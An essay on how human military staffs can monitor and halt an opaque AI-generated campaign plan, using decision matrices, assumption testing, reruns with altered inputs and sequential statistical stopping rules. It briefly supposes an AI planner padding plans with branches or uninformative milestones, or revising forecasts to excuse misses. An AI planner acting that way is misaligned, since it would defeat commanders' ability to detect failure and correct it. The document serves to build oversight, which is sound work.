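| Friendly forces | Do round trips on the new road take more than 12 hours? Does the old base still have working pumps and enough fuel? |
| Where to look, and who looks | The bridge, watched by engineers; the transport unit's log of convoy times |
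| Earliest useful time | Dusk on day 4 |
| Latest time for the observation | Dusk on day 5 |
| Latest time for the order | Dusk on day 6 |
| Action | If trips are too slow or the bridge is restricted, and the old base still works, resume deliveries from the old base |

Writing the row exposes a problem with the plan. If the coalition moves everything on day 3, the old base will have no pumps or fuel left, and the action in the last line will be impossible. Working pumps at the old site are a must, in Boisselle's sense, so the commander has to order some equipment to stay behind until at least day 8. This will slow the move a little, and he can weigh the delay without knowing why the planner wants the move.

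### What the staff can check without the reasons

Staff with ordinary competence can check most of the row (the observation, the deadline and the action) fairly well, even when the AI's reasoning is opaque. An engineer can confirm that his section can see the bridge. A supply officer can redo the fuel arithmetic, and a transport officer can say whether a day and a half is enough to turn the trucks round. They can also rehearse the row, as Boisselle's battalion does, to find out whether the observers will be in position in time.

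It is harder to know whether convoy times are the right thing to watch. The staff chose them because it understands fuel. But the planner might have moved the base because, in most of its simulated campaigns, the new site drew the enemy reserve away from the harbour. The commander would then need to know where the reserve goes, but the matrix has no row for that, and the plan could fail even if every convoy ran on time.

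If officers had written the plan themselves, they would know about the reserve because they would have argued about it in the wargame. If the AI planner fills in the matrix instead, they can test every row it supplies, but they have no good way to notice a missing row.

A staff can recover some of this knowledge by wargaming the opaque plan, since the orders state which forces go where and when. Officers playing the enemy can react to those orders as they would to any others. The counteraction is harder to play because the staff doesn't know how the planner would respond, but it can give the planner the situation and record its response. The wargame should reveal the dangers that experienced people can imagine, but it will miss any that only the planner has found.

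Slater's method helps for a different reason. It starts from what the enemy commander wants, then uses terrain and movement times to find where he will have to choose, so it doesn't depend on the reasons for the friendly plan. In Slater's example, one sketch with branching arrows covers, by his count, eleven possible enemy courses of action. Intelligence staffs usually brief only the most likely and the most dangerous.

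Bolton and Prescott suggest keeping a standing list of decisions that commanders commonly face, such as shifting the main effort, starting a new phase, committing the reserve or opening an alternative supply network. The port commander will probably face several of these whatever the planner intended, so his staff can prepare rows for them on the first day.

These methods cover the enemy, the terrain and the routine parts of a campaign, but not the particular chain of causes that is supposed to make this plan better than an ordinary one. The staff depends on the planner to predict what that chain will produce, by what date and with what probability.

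### Decision points and halt criteria

In the port row, if the convoys are slow, the commander brings the fuel from the old base and keeps heading for the port. Decision points normally give the commander another way to carry on like this. NATO's glossary ties the decision to a specific course of action, and its branches exist so that the commander can still reach the original objective. A halt criterion is used to decide whether the coalition should keep following the plan at all.

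A force can reach a decision point without anything having gone wrong. If the staff foresaw that the enemy reserve might take the northern road, and it does, the commander uses the option prepared for that case. A halt criterion is met only when events diverge from the planner's forecast, so someone must record the forecast beforehand. The same log of convoy times can inform the commander's decision and test the forecast. Round trips of 13 hours are a reason to return to the old base whatever the planner forecast, but they count as a divergence only if it forecast shorter trips.

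Decision points and halts also need different preparations. At a decision point, the commander can rely on the prepared option about as much as he relies on the rest of the plan. After a halt, he has just stopped trusting the planner, so it would be strange to fall back on another of its options. The staff needs a safer posture that it has worked out, or at least checked, itself.

Existing doctrine leaves a lot to the commander's judgment. Boisselle writes that the commander may act even if some conditions are not perfectly met, and Bolton and Prescott leave the timing of the decision to him. This is sensible when he understands the plan, because he can tell which unmet conditions matter. He often can't when the plan is opaque, which is a good argument for setting the rule in advance.

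The nearest thing to a halt criterion in current practice is operations assessment, in which a headquarters checks whether its actions are having the intended effects. Bolton and Prescott want commander's critical information requirements (CCIRs) built into assessment, so that the commander learns when the whole approach needs rethinking. They add that headquarters often give assessment low priority.

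Harrell (2026), in *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, quotes the US Army's current planning manual (November 2024), which judges a plan by whether it helps people act effectively when something unforeseen happens, rather than by whether events follow it. By that standard, a halt criterion that fired at every departure from the forecast would stop many good plans. But people adapt a plan by knowing what each part is for. A staff that doesn't know what the base move is for has little to improvise with, so a departure that would be harmless in a human plan deserves more attention in an opaque one.

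### How well staffs use these tools

Trainers have complained about this for at least 25 years. Boisselle wrote that units at the National Training Center often did not use the matrix, or left out too much detail for it to help. In *Process and Procedure*, a US Army staff college thesis, Alex (2000) argues that much tactical planning doesn't give commanders what they need to make decisions once the fighting starts. Alex mainly blames planners' neglect of decision points, the template and the matrix, and suggests that planners may disregard these tools, misunderstand them or never have learned how they fit into planning.

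The thesis also argues that staffs put too much effort into synchronising a single plan and too little into giving the commander options. An AI planner could easily make this worse if its designers reward it for finding the one best plan.

Alex points to the training centres' resident opposing force, which uses decision points systematically and has a reputation for success. This suggests the method helps, but the resident force also knows the ground much better than the visiting units it fights, so we can't tell from its record how much of its success comes from the method and how much from practice.

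Slater, who had worked as an observer at the same centre, traced the problem to the event template, which shows where the enemy should be at each hour. The matrix depends on this template, and he considered it one of the most misunderstood products in intelligence work. Most bases have no room for battalion or brigade exercises, so officers rarely see the template used and learn to skip it in briefings. The resulting matrices are poor, and commanders who use them end up reacting to the enemy.

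Larger headquarters have similar trouble. Bolton and Prescott, drawing on their own observations of joint exercises and on military lessons-learned databases, report that staffs consistently misunderstand what CCIRs are for. Many write requirements unconnected to any decision. Some confuse CCIRs with events that the commander must hear about at once, such as a serious accident, even when the commander has nothing to decide. Many units lack an efficient way to report the answers, and headquarters often fail to include their priority questions in the intelligence collection plan.

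Bolton and Prescott also say that organisations keep fighting from their original plan after circumstances have changed. This is their most worrying observation for halt criteria, because these headquarters understood their plans and had a recognised method for leaving them.

More recent Army publications suggest that the problem persists. The U.S. Army's *Military Decision-Making Process*, a handbook for commanders and staffs, aims to reverse negative trends observed at the training centres and in command exercises. According to Harrell, observers of the Army's Warfighter exercises, in which division staffs fight simulated wars, typically see planners draft a course of action and pass it on for targeting without wargaming it. The planners' daily schedule usually has one working meeting for planning, and they often try to draft and analyse the plan in the same session. Harrell says this doesn't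 work because the analysis needs a finished draft.

All of these criticisms come from trainers, whose job is to look for faults, and are based on exercises. Neither Boisselle nor Slater counts how many units made these mistakes, and their complaints don't prove that a better matrix wins more battles. Still, people who watched battalions, divisions and joint headquarters over many years describe much the same failings, and they are unlikely to all be mistaken.

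Harrell's finding matters most for opaque plans. A division that skips the wargame may still have a list of decision points, but its staff has missed the arguments that would have shown it what else to watch. A staff that receives its plan from software misses those arguments too. The Army could therefore study opaque plans now, without any AI, by comparing how soon divisions notice a failing plan when they have wargamed it and when they haven't.

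## Branches, sequels and assumptions

Spotting trouble in time helps only if the commander has a response ready. Branches and sequels are the responses a staff prepares in advance. They also record which events the planner considered, so an event that none of them covers is a better reason to doubt the planner than a setback it had prepared for.

### "What if?" and "what's next?"

In NATO doctrine, planners prepare a branch for an anticipated opportunity or reversal ("what if?") and base a sequel on the likely outcome of the current phase ("what's next?"). They find both by repeatedly asking what could happen in each phase.

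Suppose the port coalition plans to clear the shipping channel between days 10 and 20. A branch might cover what to do if the enemy has sunk a freighter across the channel, such as bringing cargo ashore by barge while engineers cut up the wreck. A sequel might cover the days after the first ship docks, when port workers and convoy guards take over the quays from the combat units. The coalition needs the sequel even if everything goes well, but it needs the branch only if the freighter is there.

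American doctrine also applies the words to whole plans. The 2017 edition of the joint manual *Joint Planning*, since replaced, treats contingency plans as branches and sequels to campaign plans. According to The Lightning Press' *Joint Planning*, a commercial reprint of American doctrine, staffs usually write these plans before a crisis and must modify them when one comes.

### Expected, covered and unforeseen events

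Campaign events fall into three classes. An expected event, such as the dip in fuel deliveries that the planner forecast for day 3, lies on the plan's main path. A covered event, such as the sunken freighter, is off the main path, but the plan has a branch for it. An unforeseen event matters to the operation, but nothing in the plan deals with it. For example, a neighbouring country might close its border on day 8 and cut off half the coalition's fuel.

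Unforeseen events are the strongest ground for reviewing an opaque plan. The planner works out an option for each event the plan covers, but if the border closes and no branch covers it, the commander has only the remaining orders, which the planner chose on the assumption that the border would be open. The closure is also evidence about the planner's model of the campaign. Either the model treated a closure as too unlikely to plan for, or it left out the neighbouring government. If it left out the government, it may be wrong about what that government will do next.

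US Army staffs already have a procedure for this, described in The Lightning Press' *Rapid Decision-Making and Synchronization Process (RDSP)*, another reprint. They watch for "variances" from the order, compare the current situation with the expected one and recommend any adjustment needed. With an opaque plan, officers would probably have to ask the AI planner for the adjustment just after learning that the planner had missed something important.

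One objection to halting at the first unforeseen event is that such events happen in every war. An older edition of the US Army's operations manual, *FM 3-0*, says that plans "forecast but do not predict". Suppose a campaign has ten decision points, and the plan has a 95% chance of covering whatever happens at each one. If these chances are independent, the plan will cover all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A commander who stopped at the first unforeseen event would abandon about 40% of such plans, including many good ones.

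A review is a more proportionate response than a halt. The staff might spend two hours checking which of the remaining orders still make sense with the border closed, and whether the planner's forecasts for the coming week can still come true.

A workable rule is to count an event missing from the plan as grounds for review only if it changes the forces, supplies, routes or time that the remaining orders need, or what the enemy or another government is likely to do. Without this limit, reviews would be endless, because no plan includes every minor event, such as a cook falling ill. When officers can't tell whether an event meets the test, they can give it to the planner as new information and see whether the orders change.

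### A branch for every outcome

Sorting events this way fails if the plan has a branch for every possible event. A planner could write one branch for low deliveries, another for high deliveries and a third for anything in between. No level of deliveries would then be unforeseen, so none would give the staff a reason to review the plan.

Software could easily produce such a plan even if nobody intended to deceive (deliberately broad coverage is a separate problem), because generating extra branches takes almost no effort. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Denzel (2026), a Marine Corps planner at U.S. Forces Japan, describes this temptation at his headquarters, where his team used Claude and other language models. He writes that the models will go into more detail for as long as anyone asks, but that "exhaustive constructs harden assumptions" and a campaign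 plan can't be both exhaustive and adaptable. This is one planner's account of one headquarters, but the temptation exists elsewhere too.

Two requirements would make it harder for a plan to seem to cover every contingency when it doesn't. The staff should count a branch only if it names the forces and supplies it needs and the latest time it can be ordered, and if the coalition could actually have those forces and supplies ready. "If deliveries fall short, adjust the supply plan" would not count. The planner should also give each branch a probability. A campaign that repeatedly ends up in branches given a 5% probability is in trouble, even if the plan has an option ready each time.

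The staff doesn't have time to inspect every possible course of the campaign. If each of ten decision points has three possible outcomes, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths through the plan. At one minute per path, an officer working around the clock would need 41 days to read them all, but the coalition has 30 days to open the port.

Each shortcut misses some problems. The ten decision points have only 30 outcomes between them, so a staff can check the branches one at a time, but two branches that look fine separately may clash. One might send the engineers to repair a bridge on day 6, while another needs them at the sunken freighter on day 7. Checking all 405 pairs of outcomes from different decision points for such clashes would take about seven hours at a minute each, and would still miss clashes that arise only when three or more branches are used.

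The staff could also check a random sample. If officers draw 300 paths and find no fault, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the paths are faulty. That could still leave almost 590 faulty paths, and the enemy may be trying to push the coalition onto one of them. A larger problem is that officers can inspect only the outcomes the planner included. If it omitted a border closure, none of the 59,049 paths contains one.

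### Good surprises

Suppose the enemy garrison abandons the harbour on day 6 without a fight, and the plan has no branch for this. The coalition is better off, but there is still reason to question the plan, because it was based on the garrison staying. That assumption was wrong about what the enemy wanted or could do, and many later orders may depend on the same mistake. If the planner moved the supply base to draw enemy forces away from the harbour, for example, the garrison may now be marching towards the base.

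According to NATO doctrine, better-than-expected outcomes can present opportunities, but the ability to exploit them depends on having anticipated them and prepared options. The American procedure for variances likewise includes looking for opportunities as well as threats.

The US Army had a surprise like this at the end of the Cold War. Its operational concept had assumed that large forces would be stationed in Europe. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) list several ways this assumption might have failed. The enemy could have overrun Europe, the Europeans could have asked the Army to leave, or American public opinion could have forced a withdrawal. Instead, the threat disappeared, which they say nobody would have picked as the most plausible of these changes. Although this was very good news, it meant the Army needed new plans.

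A result that beats a minimum forecast is consistent with it, but the garrison's departure contradicts what the planner assumed about the enemy. Such a contradiction calls for a review, but usually not a halt. The coalition can occupy the harbour while the staff works out which later orders assumed that the enemy would still be there.

### A stand-down that is always ready

If an unforeseen event makes the commander give up on the plan, he has no branch written for it and may not know what has gone wrong. One branch of every opaque plan should therefore be a prepared stand-down that he can order without a diagnosis. At the port, the forward units might fall back to a line they can defend and draw supplies from the old base. A stand-down isn't quite a branch as NATO defines it, because it postpones or gives up the original objective, but it needs the same preparation.

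A stand-down is also much easier to check than the rest of the plan. Whether the forward units can reach the safer line depends on where they are, what they have left and who is in the way, not on which of the thousands of paths brought them there. The coalition requires fuel stocks to stay at or above three days, so if falling back takes two days, the units have at least one day's fuel to spare. Officers can ask the same few questions at each of the ten decision points: is there enough fuel, is the road open, can the old base still supply the line, and who will cover the withdrawal?

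They should also mark any orders that would make the stand-down impossible. The base move on day 3 would do so if the trucks took every pump with them. Some operations include a period when the force cannot turn back, such as the first hours of a landing under fire. Preparation cannot change this, but the commander should know when that period begins and treat the last moment before it as a decision point.

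Preparing for failure can encourage the enemy to attack. Dewar and colleagues compare it to meeting a wild animal, where the right response is to stand still and look fierce, because backing away to get a head start may invite an attack. If the enemy sees the coalition preparing positions in the rear, he may conclude that one more push will be enough. The coalition may have to conceal these preparations or make them look routine.

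### Assumption-Based Planning

A staff can derive branches from the plan's assumptions as well as from events. NATO's doctrine lets planners make an assumption only if it is logical, realistic and necessary for planning to continue. They may not assume away a critical problem, such as an enemy capability. If an assumption turns out to be false, they have to plan a branch.

The American research organisation RAND developed a fuller method, called Assumption-Based Planning, for the US Army around 1990. It is a way of testing and strengthening an existing plan rather than writing a new one, which suits a staff that has received its plan from software. Dewar and colleagues divide it into five steps:

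1. **Find the important assumptions.** An assumption is a claim about the future that the plan rests on, whether or not anyone has stated it. It is important if its failure would require significant changes to the plan. Dewar, in a later book also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, renames these assumptions "load-bearing".
2. **Find the vulnerable ones.** An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could break it within the period the plan covers. Planners should ask what could happen, not what they think will happen.
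3. **Define signposts.** A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly indicates a change in how vulnerable an assumption is.
4. **Define shaping actions.** These are attempts to control whether the assumption holds.
5. **Define hedging actions.** These prepare the organisation for the assumption's failure. Dewar and colleagues strongly recommend describing a world in which the assumption has already failed, and then asking what people should do today to be ready for it.

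One load-bearing assumption at the port is that the new road can carry the convoys. It is vulnerable because a flood could close the bridge. A river level above a marked height would be a signpost, strengthening the bridge would be a shaping action, and leaving pumps at the old base would be a hedging action.

Some of these actions can wait. To decide which, Dewar and colleagues ask whether there will be a warning that the assumption is failing, and whether it will leave enough time to finish the action. If there will be no warning, they ask whether people could act quickly enough after the assumption fails. If strengthening the bridge takes a week and a flood can be predicted only two days ahead, the engineers have to start now.

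### The Army's 23 assumptions

Dewar's team ran the method's main test on a draft of the Army's concept for how it would fight up to 15 years ahead. They read the documents, interviewed the officers who had written them, and agreed with those officers on a list of 23 assumptions, 15 explicit in the documents and eight implicit.

To find out what might break these assumptions, the team surveyed 16 experts at RAND, almost half of them serving officers. Fourteen completed all three rounds. The experts were asked to imagine that they had slept for 30 years and had to guess what the Army was now for. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world, such as whether the United States was still acting as the world's policeman. Their questions showed which changes they thought would matter most.

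The team matched the questions to the assumptions and picked four pairs. In a three-day workshop, participants then imagined a world in which each assumption had failed and looked for signposts, shaping actions and hedges. They found this much easier for technology than for politics. Before American long-range weapons lost their effectiveness, somebody would have to demonstrate countermeasures and put them into service, and observers could see both steps. But the participants could find no single incident that would clearly show that the Army had lost its leading role in keeping global stability. If the United Nations sent peacekeepers to one conflict, that might be a sign of the change or an exception. The port staff should expect the same trouble with a neighbouring government's patience, which it can't measure the way it measures a river.

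There is little evidence that the method leads to better results. Dewar and colleagues write that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and they judge theirs a success because planners found it useful. Dewar's later book gives an example from 1987, when his team found that proposed military doctrine rested on an unstated assumption that the United States would keep its lead in long-range weapons. The doctrine's writers revised it to address that assumption, but the United States kept its lead, so the revision was never tested.

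These accounts come from the people who invented the method, although they report a failure. When they applied it to an early list of equipment the Army wanted, drawn up without regard to cost, they found only vague assumptions. The people who wrote the list had not yet had to make trade-offs, and a plan's trade-offs reveal what its authors believe about the future. An AI-written campaign plan should be a better subject, because it commits particular trucks to particular roads. But Dewar and colleagues consider the method most useful when an organisation's goals are themselves uncertain, and the port coalition knows exactly what it wants. The method's questions are worth borrowing, but its record doesn't show how often they would save a 30-day campaign.

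### Signposts and milestones

A signpost concerns a premise of the plan, while a milestone concerns its results. The river gauge is a signpost because it bears on whether the road will stay open. "Deliveries recover by day 7, with 80% probability" is a milestone, but it comes due after the commander's deadline. A staff that watched only milestones would often learn of a problem too late in this way. The staff planned to watch convoy times instead, which are a signpost.

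Signposts and milestones are most informative when a staff reads them together:

| | Milestones met | Milestones missed |
|---|---|---|
| **No signpost seen** | The plan is going as forecast. | The listed assumptions seem to hold, but the results are wrong. |
| **Signpost seen** | A premise may be failing, but the results haven't suffered yet. | A premise has probably failed and is affecting the results. |

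The top right-hand case is the most worrying with an opaque plan. If the bridge is open and the convoys are on time, but the forward units are still running out of fuel, the cause is something nobody put on the list. The bottom left-hand case is easy to ignore because everything still seems to be going well, but a branch is most useful then, since the commander still has time to carry it out.

Dewar and colleagues want signposts to be unambiguous and genuine. An enemy can fake a message much more easily than the level of a river. A staff that can choose between two signposts for the same assumption should prefer the one that is harder to fake.

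### Changing one assumption

Dewar's team found unstated assumptions partly by talking to the people who wrote the concept. A staff can also question an AI planner but can't rely on its answers.

The team's other technique transfers better. For each choice in a plan, the team asked what would have to be true for that choice to be right. Moving the supply base on day 3 would make sense if the new road were faster, if the old base were about to come under attack, or if the move would draw the enemy reserve away from the harbour. Officers can draw up such a list themselves, but they can't tell from it which assumptions the planner relied on.

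One proposed test is to change a single assumption in the planner's input and ask for the plan again. The planner's stated reason for moving the base is shorter deliveries in the final week. To test that reason, the staff edits the road data so that the new route is slower than the old one, changes nothing else and reruns the planner. If the new plan no longer moves the base, the road's speed is a load-bearing assumption for that order. If the new plan still moves it, the stated reason probably wasn't the one that mattered, or at least wasn't the only one. The staff doesn't have to understand the planner or believe its explanations to run this test, which directly applies Dewar's definition of a load-bearing assumption as one whose failure would change the plan.

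In Japan, Denzel's team took a broadly similar approach. It had language models produce several competing accounts of the headquarters' roles and missions, and looked for where each broke down. The accounts were tidy and plausible, but each usually favoured one role at the expense of another. The planners eventually recommended that the commander accept three separate roles instead of combining them into one. However, they were comparing descriptions of a mission, not testing which facts a particular order depended on.

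The test's most basic problem is that a planner may give different answers to the same question. Language models usually generate text partly at random, and planners that rely on random simulations can also vary. Suppose the planner orders the base move in 70% of its runs, regardless of the road data. Two runs will then differ on the move 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time even if the staff has changed nothing, so the staff can learn almost nothing from a single rerun.

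The remedy is to run the planner many times with each version of the input. If it orders the move in 14 of 20 runs with the original data and in 5 of 20 with the slower road, the rate has fallen by 45 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 28 points either way. That is good evidence that the slower road affects whether the planner orders the move. The 6 original-data runs that leave the base where it is also show that the planner can produce a plan without the move, and the commander can ask what it forecasts for those six plans.

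An order that never changes is harder to interpret, because it might be right under a wide range of conditions or the planner might be ignoring the input. Officers can check by making a change that should alter any sensible plan, such as putting the new site under water. If the planner still orders the base moved there, it is probably ignoring the input, which is a more important finding than the one they set out to test.

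The planner may also have two reasons for the same order. If it moves the base both to shorten deliveries and to draw off the enemy reserve, removing either reason alone could leave the order in place, and both assumptions would look unimportant. Testing combinations would reveal that they matter, but ten assumptions can fail in 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations. Dewar and colleagues have the same problem with their own method, and they examine failures one at a time unless a particular combination clearly needs special attention.

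Some assumptions aren't in the input, so the staff can't change them. A planner may have learned during training that defenders usually counterattack at dawn, and that assumption won't be in any file the staff can edit. Changing one fact can also make the input contradict itself. If the staff reports that the bridge is down but leaves in yesterday's records of trucks crossing it, the planner may reasonably discount the report.

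Time is the other limit. Twenty runs with the original input and twenty for each of ten changed assumptions make 220 runs. At a minute each, they would take less than four hours. A planner that simulates thousands of campaigns before producing a plan might need six hours per run, or 55 days for all 220 if it can do only one at a time. The port commander has until day 3, so his staff could test one or two assumptions at most, with far fewer than twenty runs each.

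## Milestones as predictions and how many misses should stop a plan

The port staff can test the plan's assumptions by rerunning the planner only until day 3, but it can compare the plan's predictions with events for all 30 days. The predictions to use are milestones, which are dated, observable results that the planner forecasts before execution, each with a probability. Both good and bad plans meet some milestones and miss others, so the coalition needs a rule for how many misses should stop the operation.

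### Milestones that can fail

A milestone should be specific enough that two officers who disagree about the plan would still agree on whether it was met. An example is "By dusk on day 4, the transport unit's log will show at least half the convoys finishing the round trip in under 12 hours (90%)." "The supply situation will improve" is too vague, because officers who like the plan will always find some improvement to point to.

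The date has to leave time to act, and day 7, the date forecast for a fuel recovery, was too late for that. The probability matters because a miss is alarming for a 99% forecast but ordinary for a 55% one.

It is harder to make sure that the result would be unlikely if the plan were wrong. "The trucks will leave the old base on day 3" is observable, dated and 99% likely, but the trucks will leave whether or not the move is wise. Let p be the planner's probability for a milestone, and let q be the probability that it comes true if the plan is failing. Then:

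- a hit multiplies the evidence against the plan by q/p;
- a miss multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − p).

For the trucks, p and q are both 99%, so both factors equal 1 and the staff learns nothing about the plan either way. Padding the list with such forecasts would make the plan's record look good while barely testing the plan.

### Why one miss isn't enough

The simplest halt criterion is to stop at the first miss. Suppose the port plan has 20 independent milestones and correctly gives each a 90% chance of being met. The chance of meeting all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the commander would stop the plan about 88% of the time even though its probabilities were right.

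He could instead wait for all 20 results and count the misses. A correct plan has only a 4% chance of missing five or more, so five misses would be good evidence against the plan, but he wouldn't have the full count until day 30. If the staff ran the same kind of test after every milestone, and stopped whenever a correct plan would have had less than a 5% chance of missing so many, the chance of stopping a correct plan at some point would rise to about 9%, and it would keep rising with more milestones.

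Scientists make this mistake often. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. A researcher who keeps checking an ordinary test will eventually get a significant result, even if there is no real effect. A commander has to keep checking milestones as the campaign unfolds, so he needs a test that remains valid under repeated checks.

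### Multiplying the evidence

The American statistician Abraham Wald worked out such a test during the Second World War. According to the encyclopaedia article *Sequential Analysis*, the theory grew out of testing military equipment. Inspectors who test shells by firing them want to fire as few as possible, and they can often identify a very good or very bad batch early. In Wald's method, described in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), the tester computes after each observation how much more probable the results so far are under one hypothesis than under the other. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that, among tests with the same error rates, this one needs the fewest observations on average.

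For the port, suppose the planner gives each milestone a 90% chance of being met, and the rival hypothesis is that the plan is failing and the chance is only 60%. A miss is 0.4/0.1 = 4 times as likely under the rival hypothesis, and a hit is 0.6/0.9 = 2/3 as likely. The score for evidence against the plan starts at 1. The staff multiplies it by 4 after each miss and by 2/3 after each hit, and the commander stops the plan if the score reaches 20.

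Three opening misses take the evidence to 4, then 16, then 64, which stops the plan. Two are not quite enough. Officers don't need to do the multiplication in the field, because the rule fits on a card:

| Total misses | Stop the plan if they have all happened by |
|---|---|
| 3 | the 5th milestone |
| 4 | the 10th |
| 5 | the 14th |
| 6 | the 19th |

If the planner's probabilities are correct given everything that has gone before, the evidence has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching the threshold of 20, however many milestones there are and however often the staff looks. An ordinary test does not give this guarantee. The guarantee follows from a theorem in Jean Ville's 1939 doctoral thesis, and Ramdas and colleagues explain it as a bet.

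A sceptic starts with $1 and bets against the planner at the planner's own odds. A hit leaves her with two-thirds of her money, and a miss gives her four times as much. If each milestone has a 90% chance of being hit, her average after one bet is 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 4 = $1, and it stays at $1 if she reinvests everything in later bets. This is still true if she plans to quit as soon as she has $20 or more. Her chance of ever getting there is therefore at most 1 in 20, since even a 6% chance would raise her average to at least 0.06 × $20 = $1.20.

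For 20 independent milestones, the true chance of a false stop is even lower, about 2.4%. The same argument applies to other thresholds, so the coalition could hold a review when the evidence reaches 5 and pause when it reaches 10. The chance of ever holding a review without cause would be at most 20%, and the chance of ever pausing without cause would be at most 10%.

An evidence level of 20 means that the observed results are 20 times as likely if the plan is failing as if it is sound. The chance that the plan is failing also depends on what the commander believed beforehand. If he thought the plan equally likely to be sound or failing, he should now put the chance of failure at about 95%. If he was 90% sure that it was sound, he should put it at only 69%, because the odds of failure rise from 1 to 9 to 20 to 9.

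Wald's original test also has a lower boundary, at which the inspector accepts the batch and stops testing. With typical settings (a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting and a 20% chance of wrongly accepting), the port staff would declare the plan sound if it met its first four milestones. Stopping makes sense for a batch of shells, which doesn't change after the test. In a campaign the enemy is still acting after the fourth milestone, so it is safer to drop the lower boundary and keep checking milestones.

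### Slow detection

A rule that rarely stops a sound plan will often be late to stop a failing one. If the plan really meets only 60% of its milestones, the logarithm of the evidence grows by an average of 0.4 × ln 4 − 0.6 × ln 1.5 ≈ 0.31 per milestone. Reaching the stopping threshold of ln 20 ≈ 3.0 therefore takes about ten milestones, or slightly more because the last miss usually carries the total past the threshold.

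With 20 milestones spread over 30 days, the tenth falls due on day 15. The test would have caught about 64% of such failing plans by then and 87% by the end, so roughly one in eight would run its full course without reaching the threshold. If the planner supplied only ten milestones, the coalition would catch only about 64%.

A known end date improves the test slightly. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a threshold below 20 can give the same 5% limit if the staff fixes the number of observations in advance. For 20 independent milestones, a threshold of 12 keeps the chance of a false stop at about 4.6%. Missing the first two milestones would then be enough to stop the plan, and the test would catch 91% of the 60% plans instead of 87%. But the coalition loses the guaranteed 5% limit if the campaign overruns and the staff keeps counting.

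### Milestones that fail together

The condition "given everything that has gone before" is strict. Suppose five of the port milestones all depend on one bridge, which has a 10% chance of closing. Each milestone is 90% likely on its own, so the planner's figures look right. But if the bridge closes, all five fail and the evidence rises to 4⁵ = 1,024. The commander would therefore stop the plan 10% of the time, twice the rule's limit, even though each forecast was accurate on its own.

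The milestones don't have to be independent, but the planner's probabilities have to allow for earlier results. For example, it could give a later milestone a 90% chance if the bridge is open at dawn and a 5% chance if it is closed. If the staff's rival forecast is also 5% with the bridge closed, a miss caused by the closure multiplies the evidence by 1, which leaves it unchanged. The planner has to supply these conditional figures before the operation, because otherwise it could revise them to excuse each miss.

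When several milestones fall due on the same day and nobody is sure how they are related, the staff can average the factors instead of multiplying them. Ramdas and colleagues point out that averaging is valid however the milestones depend on each other. Five misses on one day then raise the evidence by a factor of 4, not 1,024. This is cautious, because if the five failures had separate causes, averaging would discard most of the evidence they provided. It would be better to spread the milestones over different days.

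### Plans that go wrong late

A run of early successes makes the basic test slow to detect a later decline. After ten hits, the evidence has fallen to (2/3)¹⁰, or about 0.017. Five misses in a row raise it only to 17.8, so the commander has to wait for a sixth. If the plan's success rate dropped to 60% after the tenth milestone, the test would need about 23 more milestones on average, and the port campaign has only ten left.

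The calculation is correct if the question is whether the planner was wrong from the start. But a planner could be right for two weeks and then wrong because the enemy changed his behaviour, and ten good results from before the change are weak evidence of what will happen after it.

The British statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy in 1954, the cumulative-sum rule, usually called CUSUM. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, give it in the form

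new evidence = factor for the latest result × max(old evidence, 1).

If hits have pushed the evidence below 1, the staff resets it to 1 before the next multiplication. Whether they follow ten hits or a hundred, three misses in a row then raise the evidence to 4, 16 and 64, and the plan stops.

Using this rule means losing the lifetime limit on false stops. Statisticians judge CUSUM by its average run length, the average number of observations before a false alarm. Ramdas (2026) notes in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* that a rule can have a long average run length and still be certain to give a false alarm eventually. He also proves that with a threshold of b, rules of this type have at most a t/b chance of a false alarm in the first t observations. With a threshold of 20 and 20 milestones, that bound is 100%, which is no guarantee. A threshold of 400 would lower it to 5%, but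 then even a plan that failed completely would have to miss five milestones in a row before the rule stopped it.

The actual risk is much lower than the bound. The two rules compare as follows for a plan that really does meet 90% of its milestones:

| | Basic test | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Misses in a row needed after ten hits | 6 | 3 |
| False stops within 20 milestones | about 2.4% | about 8% |
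| Guarantee at a threshold of 20 | at most a 5% chance of a false stop, ever | at least 20 milestones before a false stop, on average |

Shin and colleagues report that when it is known how results behave before and after the change, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay of any rule with the same average run length. But this work normally assumes a lot of data, as their example shows. They tracked the points margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, over eight seasons and detected the improvement that followed LeBron James's return in 2014. They set their rule to allow an average of one false alarm per thousand games, whereas a commander would be unlikely to have even 20 milestones.

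For the port, it is probably best to run both the basic test and CUSUM. If the basic test reaches 20, that would be grounds for a stand-down, because its false-stop rate has a firm limit. If only CUSUM reaches 20, the staff would review what has changed since the good results.

### Bold predictions

Adding milestones would speed up the test, but using more informative ones speeds it up far more. Suppose the planner gives a 95% chance to something that the human staff thinks is only 20% likely. A miss then multiplies the evidence against the planner by 0.8/0.05 = 16, and two misses multiply it by 256. If the staff's view is right, there is a 64% chance that the plan stops after two such milestones and a 90% chance that it stops by the third.

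At the port, the planner might predict that the enemy reserve will turn towards the new supply base by day 5. The staff would think this very unlikely, because none of them had thought of the base as bait. Officers could also use the largest disagreements between the planner and the staff to decide what to watch. They could then add the reserve to the decision support matrix without learning why the planner expects it to move.

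Bold predictions also count in the plan's favour when they come true. If the planner gave each of two milestones a 95% chance, the staff gave each 20%, and both were met, the results are (0.95/0.2)² ≈ 23 times as likely under the planner's view as under the staff's. That is a good reason to trust the planner over the staff on similar questions, but it doesn't show that the whole plan will succeed, since another planner might have made the same two predictions and still been wrong about the harbour.

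The 5% limit holds even if the staff's numbers are wrong. The staff can bet on anything, provided it chooses each bet before seeing the result, because the game is still fair if the planner's odds are correct. Bad bets only slow the test. If the staff bets that the plan will meet 20% of these milestones and it is in fact meeting 60%, the test takes about 17 milestones on average, while a bet on 60% would have taken five or six.

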